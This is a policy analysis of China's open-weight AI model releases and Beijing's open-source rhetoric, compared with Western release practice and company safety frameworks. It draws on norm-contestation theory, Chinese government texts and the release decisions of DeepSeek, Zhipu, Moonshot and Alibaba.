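# China's open-weight AI models and the dispute over Western release norms

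## Open weights, Western release practice and what contesting a norm means

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download. They can then run the model on their own machines and modify it. Most leading Western developers keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead, citing safety as one reason. Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen series, and Chinese officials present this as fairness towards poorer countries. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), Chinese diplomacy used to concentrate on infrastructure and technical standards and now aims to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance more broadly. Observers disagree about whether publishing weights is part of that effort or mostly a way for companies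 to attract users. It is also unclear how far the West has a settled release norm for China to contest.

### Open, closed and open source

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces the weights, which developers can share or withhold. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes several levels of access. At one extreme, nobody outside the company can use the model. More often, the company offers it through an app or through an interface that other firms' software can send requests to. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. All of these models count as closed. A model is open-weight if users can download its weights, as they can with DeepSeek R1 or with Llama 4, from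 the American company Meta. A few developers also publish the training code and data.

Only that last group comes close to "open source" in the strict sense. In software, the term means that anyone may inspect a program, change it and pass it on. An open-source AI model would have to include the code and data as well as the weights, because nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases developers call open leave these parts out. Llama, for instance, comes without its training code and under a restrictive licence. Chinese policy texts also often use "open source" to mean only that people can download the weights.

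The looser usage does less harm in discussions of safety than one might expect, since the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model. Licences do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but people who saved a copy still have it and can post it elsewhere. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model fixes it once for all users. With an open-weight model, it can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch. It also cannot see how people use the model, because the model runs on their computers and the company receives no record of their requests. Users can also remove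 the developer's safeguards, or weaken them by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

The same facts make open weights attractive. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send sensitive records to a foreign company. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their language when no large firm would do it for them. Outside researchers can study the weights and find faults that the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues even call open weights critical if most of the world's people are to take part in developing AI. Any limit on release therefore takes away some of these benefits, and much of the loss falls on people who could never have paid for the training themselves. This gives poorer countries a stake in what can look like a quarrel between American and Chinese companies.

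### The Western practice

OpenAI set the best-known precedent on 14 February 2019, when it published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for a discussion of what AI researchers should publish.

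In May OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to look for harm. It released the full model in November. Partners at Cornell University had surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Another group of partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

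Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics working on language processing as largely negative about OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had also released a model, Grover, in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

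GPT-2 is weak evidence for either side, because nine uneventful months with a model that wrote plausible paragraphs reveal little about models that can help with a cyberattack. The episode matters more for introducing staged release, a procedure that has since changed. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full, but most leading Western firms now keep the weights of their strongest models private and give the public access through a service they monitor. OpenAI released no further open-weight language model until August 2025, when it published two called gpt-oss. Before releasing them, it altered them as a hostile user might and reported that even the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high-risk capabilities.

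Thresholds of this kind come from company safety frameworks, documents in which a developer writes down the conditions for going ahead with a model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them clause by clause. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it came up with the idea.)

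In a typical framework, the company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. It decides what level of that capability would be alarming and tests its models against that level, typically during training and before and after deployment. If a model reaches the level, the company must add safeguards before deploying it and protect the weights more closely against theft. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It also has a higher "Critical" threshold, at which it requires safeguards even during development.

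Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks do not amount to a general ban on publishing weights, since Meta has a framework and still publishes weights. But a threshold restricts open release more than closed release, because a developer that has promised to keep safeguards in place can do so only on its own servers.

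Companies wrote these promises voluntarily and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz identified the main change as the loss of an earlier commitment to hold back releases, and reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. The research institute GovAI was more forgiving. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

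"Western norm" is therefore a loose term for the practice of some leading firms. Two of the twelve on METR's list, Naver and G42, are from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No treaty has required the practice, but some law has begun to build on it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that covers similar steps. Both leave much of the decision about where to draw the lines to the developer.

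Western companies also differ widely among themselves. Özcan and colleagues found neither a common standard nor an international consensus on when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights. Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework. Mistral, the leading French developer of open-weight models, had no framework as extensive as those of its American peers. One firm can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes something comparable after minimal testing. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration in favour of open-source AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Open release also has American roots. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama.

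### Contesting a norm

Scholars of international relations commonly define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a particular kind. It carries a sense of obligation, which separates it from a habit. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue that for a norm to be stable, most actors must comply with it, and when one doesn't, the others must still describe that as a breach.

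Release control meets neither test well. Many developers publish strong models, and few people accuse them of violating a duty they had accepted. The narrower idea that nobody should publish a model that tests have shown to be seriously dangerous probably has a better claim to be a norm, or at least an emerging one. A Chinese company that publishes an ordinary model goes against release control but not against this narrower idea.

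At its simplest, contestation is disagreement over a norm. In *A Theory of Contestation*, Antje Wiener (2017) defines it as a social practice of objecting to something that matters to people, but she also includes critical engagement meant to settle what a norm means or how to carry it out. Wiener (2020) calls objection reactive contestation and critical engagement proactive contestation. She holds that governance gains legitimacy when everyone with a stake in a norm has a regular chance to dispute it, and she expects clashes whenever people from different backgrounds meet over a norm, because they understand it differently. On this view, the complaint that a handful of Californian companies decided what is too dangerous to share is serious, whether or not their decisions were right.

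Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on what is being disputed. In applicatory contestation, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it applies to a given situation and what it requires there. This happens constantly, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and it usually makes the rule clearer. Validity contestation (which they called "justificatory" in 2013) challenges the obligation itself. If it persists, breaches spread, others stop condemning them and the norm decays.

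Their two cases show the difference. States argued at length about when to apply the responsibility to protect, the principle that outsiders should act if a government fails to shield its people from atrocities. Such arguments typically strengthened the principle. The dispute over the ban on commercial whaling also began with questions of application, but it later became a dispute about whether there should be a ban at all, which increasingly damaged the norm.

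Applied to AI, validity contestation would mean a government declaring that developers should publish every model, however dangerous, because no one has the right to withhold knowledge. In an applicatory dispute, the government would agree that nobody should publish a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but would argue that a particular model falls well short of that.

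A country may also take over a foreign norm and remake it, which Amitav Acharya calls localization. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004) he defines this as local actors reworking foreign ideas until they fit local beliefs and practices, and he argues that most disputes over norms end this way rather than in wholesale acceptance or rejection. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had found that the region's rulers borrowed Indian ideas selectively to strengthen their own institutions. His modern cases come from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In the 1990s it adapted a European idea of common security and built a new regional forum on it, but a proposal to relax its rule against interference in members' internal affairs mostly failed. For model release, localization might mean that a government adopts the practice of testing models against thresholds, but has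 a ministry make the decision and fits the tests into its existing licensing system.

These categories blur in practice. An official can object to who sets the limits without directly addressing whether there should be limits, or where. But a government that feels excluded from setting the limits may come to reject the limits themselves. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that in their contemporary cases, whether disputes over a norm's application became disputes over its validity depended on how fair people thought the procedures of international institutions were. In their historical cases, it depended on the challengers' relative power.

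### The question for the evidence

Does China reject limits on releasing dangerous models, or does it dispute who sets them and where they begin?

Neither speeches nor conduct alone can settle whether a norm is being contested. Stimmer observes in *The Politics of International Norms* that scholars count actions as well as words as contestation, but actions need interpreting. A company may publish its weights to attract customers or get help from outside programmers, without objecting to any norm. Releasing a model that no one has shown to be dangerous is therefore weak evidence of rejection. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer published a model after its own tests had revealed a serious danger, and officials defended the decision on principle. A Chinese law that allowed a ministry to stop a release on safety grounds would be evidence against rejection, particularly if the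 ministry used that power.

China may also not have a single position on release. *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (2025), an article that applies norm research to Chinese AI governance, finds that ideas of proper conduct vary by field, by issue and by which actors dominate the field. A diplomat at the United Nations, a commerce official and the head of a start-up could each view release differently.

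The answer affects which red lines are possible. A red line is a limit on AI behaviour, use, development or release that no one may cross under any circumstances. It is stricter than a company's capability threshold, which a developer may pass once it has added enough safeguards. Governments that disagree only about where limits should begin, or who should set them, could still agree on a few red lines for release. If one of the two main producers of strong models rejects any such limits, no red line that depends on keeping weights unreleased will work.

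## What Chinese government texts say about open source

Chinese officials have promoted open source in AI since 2017, usually in a phrase or two inside a long document about growth, security or development aid. These phrases matter because if the government rejected every limit on releasing dangerous models, it would have to defend that position somewhere, most naturally in these documents. The documents give Beijing's justification for open source but can't establish its motive, since a government that wanted foreign customers for its cloud companies could make the same arguments as one that cared about poor countries. They also don't require any company to publish its next model.

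### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to China's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the drafters could not have had today's language models in mind, because the Google paper that led to them was only days old. The phrase then meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances across sectors, but it now also covers open weights. The 2017 date counts against the view that Beijing took up openness to oppose Western release practice, because there was hardly such a practice before OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

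In 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. The version that China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations commission opens with two ideas that recur in the later texts: development and security deserve equal emphasis, and countries should build "open, fair and effective" governance through dialogue. "Open" here describes how countries make rules, not the release of model weights. According to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026), China also used the initiative to call for equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI.

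The following year the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-initiated resolution on AI capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and technology to develop and use AI. China published its own capacity-building plan that September. Alex He's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* describes the priorities of both texts as connectivity, digital infrastructure and the use of AI in industry, especially in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. The link to open source is clearer in later commentary. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, presents the resolution alongside a claim that China lowers technological barriers by sharing through open-source communities. Governments that joined the consensus did not endorse open weights by doing so.

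The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is more specific. China released it in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its fifth point proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms and the sharing of "basic resources" to lower barriers for newcomers. It also calls for a compliance system for open source, and technical safety guidelines for the communities.

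The offer is limited in two ways. First, the material developers would share under the plan includes documentation for APIs (the interfaces that other firms' software uses), which companies with closed models also publish. Second, the plan limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, without defining the term or naming anyone to apply it. The plan also suggests managing AI safety by category and tier, but it does not connect the tiers to the release of weights.

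Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that China would increase its open-source efforts, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025). He also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, sent ministries and provincial governments its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (China's State Council, 2025), lists "open sharing" among its guiding principles, directly before "secure and controllable". Zhang Kailin, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, presented the policy to reporters for foreign audiences. In footage from CCTV+'s *China-AI/Global Cooperation* (2025), Zhang promises an "inclusive open-source development path" and wider access to foundational resources.

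### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi first attended the Shanghai conference in 2026. His keynote carries more authority than any plan, and commentators have paid much attention to one line in it. The official English translation, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), contains four "observations", on growth, security, culture and global governance.

Xi urged countries to seize a rare opportunity and "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The line comes before he turned to poorer countries, in a passage about the economic goals of upgrading old industries, cultivating new ones and letting every sector benefit. "Encourage" is mild wording, and Xi did not mention weights or say that any developer has a duty to publish.

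Xi also asked governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary" risks seriously and to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Near the end of the speech, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

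What Xi meant by control is less certain. Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it is unclear whether the leadership shares Western safety researchers' worry about systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) directly equates human control in China with control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The difference may not matter much for the release of weights, because fear of either disorder or runaway software would give the leadership grounds for keeping some models off the internet.

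Immediately after demanding human control, Xi asked countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" on AI and to reject the idea that one state's security comes before everyone else's. Alex He takes China's opposition to the "over-securitization" of AI as implicit criticism of American-led export controls. Xi was objecting to excess and to one state deciding for the rest. He cannot have meant that security never justifies a restriction, because he had just asked for more security measures himself. The dispute is therefore applicatory, meaning that it is about where limits apply. His complaint can also be compared with Announcement No. 48, an October 2026 notice in which two Chinese ministries proposed AI export controls of their own.

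Xi said in the third observation that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. Open weights could serve that aim, since people can adapt them to local languages. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would apply the principle evenly. Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its own government data and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

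The moral language comes in the fourth observation, where Xi described AI as an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and urged countries to help the Global South with capacity-building and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". He did not say what the old injustice was, though listeners from former colonies could infer what he meant. At the start of the speech, he had described the steam engine, electricity and the internet as leaps forward without mentioning the countries they left behind.

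He did not present open source as the remedy either. He promised three things for the next five years, none of which requires China to publish model weights: 5,000 training opportunities, AI centres with six international groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system.

The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), keeps the lines on open source, overstretched national security, historical injustice and human control. It omits the sentences on loss of control and collective wisdom. These choices may hint at what diplomats wanted foreign audiences to hear, but this is weak evidence because any summary has to cut something.

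The harsher language about the West comes mainly from state media. Lim and Wen report that Chinese outlets have portrayed American technology controls as an attempt to put up an "AI Iron Curtain". The day before the speech, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote of exploring "another order" through an open-source ecosystem that all countries would build together. In the China Daily opinion piece *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), Evan Freidin contrasts AI as a tool for everyone with AI controlled by an elite, and calls openness central to Beijing's vision. Freidin supports this with a quotation from Xi that joins two sentences from distant parts of the speech and reverses their order, putting the one about AI as a "symphony of international cooperation" before the one about open source. Freidin also concedes that open weights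 carry a risk of misuse.

Officials may well approve of such commentary, but no ministry signed it, so it is weak evidence that the Chinese government rejects limits as a matter of principle.

### WAICO, the action plan and the BRICS proposal

On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. WAICO is based in Shanghai and, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, operates outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no Western country. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), gives WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance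 and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but does not mention open source.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina, sees WAICO as a bet that a Shanghai-based alternative will appeal to developing countries, many of which cannot afford the best American models and distrust institutions they had no part in building. She thinks WAICO is a better offer than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance bodies, which had little success, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining support.

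The NDRC and other departments published a more useful text on 17 July, an eight-part plan for international cooperation on AI. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes it as a to-do list for the new organisation, WAICO, although the plan does not mention WAICO by name. The financial news outlet Yicai printed the Chinese text in *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026). The third part encourages countries to build an international open-source community and promote the sharing of general-purpose large models, basic algorithms and software tools. It supports countries developing local versions of open-source models. It also calls for countries to write compliance rules and safety guidelines together, and to keep the whole ecosystem "safe and orderly".

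This text comes closer to endorsing open weights than the 2025 plan or Xi's speech. The 2025 plan referred to "basic resources", while this text names large models. Its open-source passage omits the word "non-sensitive", though "safe and orderly" could serve the same purpose. It still sets no date, names no company and does not specify how capable a model can be before sharing should stop. The remaining seven parts cover data, computing power, industrial use, training, standards, safety and ethics, and one includes affordable computing services for developing countries, so Chinese planners evidently think of access as much more than downloadable models.

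A week later China hosted an AI forum of the Asia-Pacific economic grouping APEC, whose members include the United States. In the forum's statement, APEC (2026) encouraged members to support open-source models that have strong safeguards in development and deployment, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. This commits members to little, but it suggests that Washington and Beijing can both accept open source as a general good, and that their disagreements would be about particular models and controls.

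Xi made his most direct offer on 13 September, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Under the first of five initiatives in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), on "open source and inclusive AI", China would take the lead in creating a BRICS open-source community, support cooperation on large language models and hold seminars and training courses. Xi also said that international rules must be written by all countries and applied without double standards.

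The summit's joint declaration did not mention the proposal. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, concludes that it failed to persuade the other leaders. That may be too strong, because the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi's speech. However, China could have pressed for a mention while diplomats were drafting the text, so either it did not try or the others did not agree. The declaration does call for cooperation on access to AI resources, with safety and reliability as conditions.

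### The argument from fairness

None of these texts sets out the case for openness as a single argument. Assembled from the speeches and plans, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI rests on knowledge that all of humanity produced, so every country has a claim to its benefits.
2. A few countries and companies control the strongest AI.
3. Earlier technological revolutions left many countries behind, and excluding them from this one would repeat the injustice.
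4. Open source gives those countries models that they can run, adapt and build on.
5. Therefore the leading countries should share AI openly, and should not stretch national security into a reason for withholding it.

A defender of closed release can accept a fair amount of this. The second premise is hard to deny. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But he was talking about who governs AI, and a treaty could give every state a say over release without putting any more models online.

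The first premise is more problematic. Developers did train their models on writing from all over the world, but new medicines also draw on generations of shared science, and most governments still let companies patent them. A common origin may give everyone a claim to some of the benefit, but it doesn't settle whether that benefit should come as weights, cheap access to a service, or money.

Chinese texts also differ on whether AI already is an international public good. The foreign ministry's English version of the 2025 plan says it is one. Geopolitechs's translation of the plan calls it only a "potential" one, and a line of Xi's in Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) says it "should be" one. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published weights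 come close to meeting this definition, but closed models and the chips that both kinds of model run on do not. "Should be" is therefore the more accurate wording, but it expresses an aspiration and gives nobody a present right to the weights.

On the third premise, the defender would say that a company with a closed model keeps its weights from Germany as well as Ghana, so it isn't singling out poor countries. The obvious reply is that the effects are unequal, because Germany can more easily pay for a service or finance its own model, and a country that depends on a foreign service can lose it if the provider's government intervenes. Both points seem partly right, and which is stronger depends on whether injustice requires an intention to exclude.

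Weights alone are not enough to achieve what the fourth premise describes. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The NDRC's planners presumably know this, since they included computing power and training in the same plan.

The argument's biggest gap is between its premises and its conclusion. Even if openness repairs an injustice, it does not follow that a developer should publish a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Countries with weak health systems would be among the worst hit if someone used such a weapon. The argument also needs the premise that the model is not too dangerous to share. Chinese drafters leave room for this premise with the terms "non-sensitive" and "safe and orderly", as Xi did when he spoke of control. With that premise added, the conclusion becomes that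 leading countries should share the models that are safe enough. A Western laboratory with capability thresholds could agree to that, but it would then disagree with Beijing about who decides what is safe enough, and on what evidence.

In a more radical version of the argument, leaving a country out is always an injustice, so every decision to withhold a model wrongs someone, however careful the tests behind it. A government could use this to attack the very idea of limits, which would be validity contestation. The Chinese plans and speeches contain the material for such an argument, but the argument itself does not appear in them.

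### How firm is the commitment?

Analysts disagree about how much China promised in July. Schaefer heard a renewed commitment to open source, which she found notable because of speculation that rising costs and risks would soon push Chinese companies to close their models. Lim and Wen also describe a pledge. But Schaefer says only that China is not ready to abandon open source "just yet", and she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

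Webster objects to treating one line of the speech as a decision. In 2014 Xi declared that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development, and a key Chinese regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis. Webster finds the same idea in the first two observations of the 2026 speech. On this reading, the leadership knows that openness and control can conflict, insists on both, and has not yet worked out how to balance them.

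Alex He finds that neither Xi's speech, nor the conference chair's statement, nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models, although all three emphasised openness and wider access. He nevertheless expects China to stay with open models for now, because they serve its interests while its companies are catching up.

That is a fair description of the speech, which encourages open source without promising to publish anything. It needs qualifying for the other texts. According to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), the chair's statement highlighted open-source development, along with risk management and stronger safeguards for frontier models. The NDRC's plan, which is not among the three texts Alex He lists, names large models as something to share. Webster's reading fits the whole set best, because the 2025 plan, "AI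 Plus", the speech and the NDRC's plan all include both openness and control.

The emphasis may be shifting towards control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, recalls that Chinese leaders used to mention safety last or as a formality, and thinks its prominence in July marks a subtle but real change. Lu suggests that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of these models as a distant concern while the models lagged, but now need to address it if they want to lead internationally. Lu thinks it is still unclear whether action will follow. Officials could cite Xi's first observation to allow a laboratory's next release, or his second to block it.

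## What DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers say and release

Chinese officials can encourage open source, but for now companies mostly decide whether to publish a model. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. DeepSeek publishes the same models it sells, ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has changed its approach several times. Several executives have explained their choices in interviews, so readers can compare their stated reasons with what their companies released.

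### DeepSeek

DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek has published every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long presented open release as a matter of principle. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up.

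Liang apparently gave a fuller explanation in May 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with investors. A transcript began circulating in July, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, according to Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site that hosts a copy. It is probably genuine. ChinaTalk relays reports that the leak made Liang so angry he paused a funding round, and Fortune (2026) separately reports that he promised investors he would keep developing open-source models.

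In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's vision requires openness. He says employees take pride in it, which helps keep the team together, and he calls the team's stability the company's one core interest. He mentions another company, whose name is hidden in the transcript, that seems to publish its models only because it has to. He says DeepSeek's strongest models will probably be open too, because he can't see what ByteDance gains by keeping its own closed.

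Liang's commercial argument is that anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and sell access to the model, but nobody else can run it as cheaply. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, which he equates with roughly a sixfold profit. If a batch of requests costs DeepSeek $1 to answer and it charges $6, an outside host that needs $20 to do the same work cannot compete. If DeepSeek charged $100, the same host could undercut it and still make money. Releasing the weights therefore loses DeepSeek no money at its current margin, but it would limit any attempt to charge far more. Liang thinks restraint is the better strategy anyway, because a company that wants 5% of the world's economic output will lose to one that would settle for 1%.

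The margin is plausible, since DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that its profit on R1's paid service was 545%. The claim about other hosts is harder to check, and Liang made it while seeking money from his audience. It is also hard to reconcile with his offer to help anyone, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce DeepSeek's work, because such help should shrink the cost advantage. He answers that large companies struggle to organise the many small improvements involved and very small ones lack the staff. If he is right, DeepSeek can share its work and keep its cost advantage for as long as its engineers stay ahead.

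### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, adopted open release later. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an interview with Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product, who said the release of R1 convinced the company's leadership that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn something from paid access and partnerships. Li also cited trust, saying that a Chinese company that offers only a service won't get into the American market because "people just don’t accept your API".

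Zhipu's releases matched this account until the summer of 2026. It gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights under the MIT licence three days later, according to a programmer's running log of Chinese releases (Willison (2026), in *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*). But when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It published them on 28 August, after missing its own deadline. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out that the licence is not MIT.

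In November Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 through a subscription for programmers, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The company said it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening".

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has publicly changed his mind about publishing models. In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, he told an interviewer that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and that laggards might do it to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as partly belief and partly market strategy. He expected openness to bring customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2, but not to improve the underlying model. Kotasthane and colleagues quote both interviews.

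Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It was first available only through Moonshot's own services, but the company promised the weights by 27 July and published them that day. K3's licence is much stricter than K2's, which was the MIT licence plus a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

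K3's licence contains a new condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates have together earned more than $20 million over twelve consecutive months. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

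A ministry that runs K3 on its own machines pays Moonshot nothing, but Amazon or a large regional cloud company has to negotiate with Moonshot. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and few organisations have the hardware to run a model that large, so many will use it through a host that has a deal with Moonshot. Seven hosts offered K3 on the first day, most at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot protects its income with a contract, while DeepSeek relies on lower prices. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and does not describe the licence as open source.

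MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has restricted use further. Its vice president, Mars Xue (2026), said in *SHF2026* that the company aims to "share the intelligence with global users, with everyone". But BestHub, a website for programmers, reports that the licence for MiniMax's M2.7 model forbids commercial use without written permission, including paid products built on modified versions. A start-up in a poorer country could study M2.7 freely but would need MiniMax's permission to sell anything made with it.

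### Alibaba as the test case

Alibaba is the most useful company for comparing explanations because it has published some strong models and withheld others. Its large cloud business lets it either sell access to its models or publish them and rent out the computers people run them on.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has justified openness by arguing that open models increase demand for AI, and so for the computing power that Alibaba sells. In early 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source, unlike companies such as Alibaba and Google that also own cloud businesses. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the growth in its AI business to developers who build on free Qwen models.

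Alibaba usually hasn't published its best models. It published most of the Qwen 3 family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to a January 2026 Chinese press report cited by Cheung and Wang, Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish the weights in full, but management cared more about revenue from paid access. Cheung and Wang think this dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

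That account is second-hand, but Alibaba's next decisions fit it. The company withheld the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, which Webster thinks was most likely for business reasons. It did publish a 27-billion-parameter version. By Alibaba's own figures, this version was better at programming than the company's previous open flagship, which was almost fifteen times as large. In May, Alibaba also withheld Qwen 3.7 Max.

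Two months later Alibaba reversed itself. In July it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. It did so by mid-August, asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot does. Willison relays a theory from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that Xi's speech of 17 July, which called for encouraging open source, may have influenced the decision. The timing fits, since Alibaba made its announcement within three days of the speech. But Kimi K3 had also been announced within four days of Alibaba's decision, giving developers an open alternative of similar size, and that could also explain the change.

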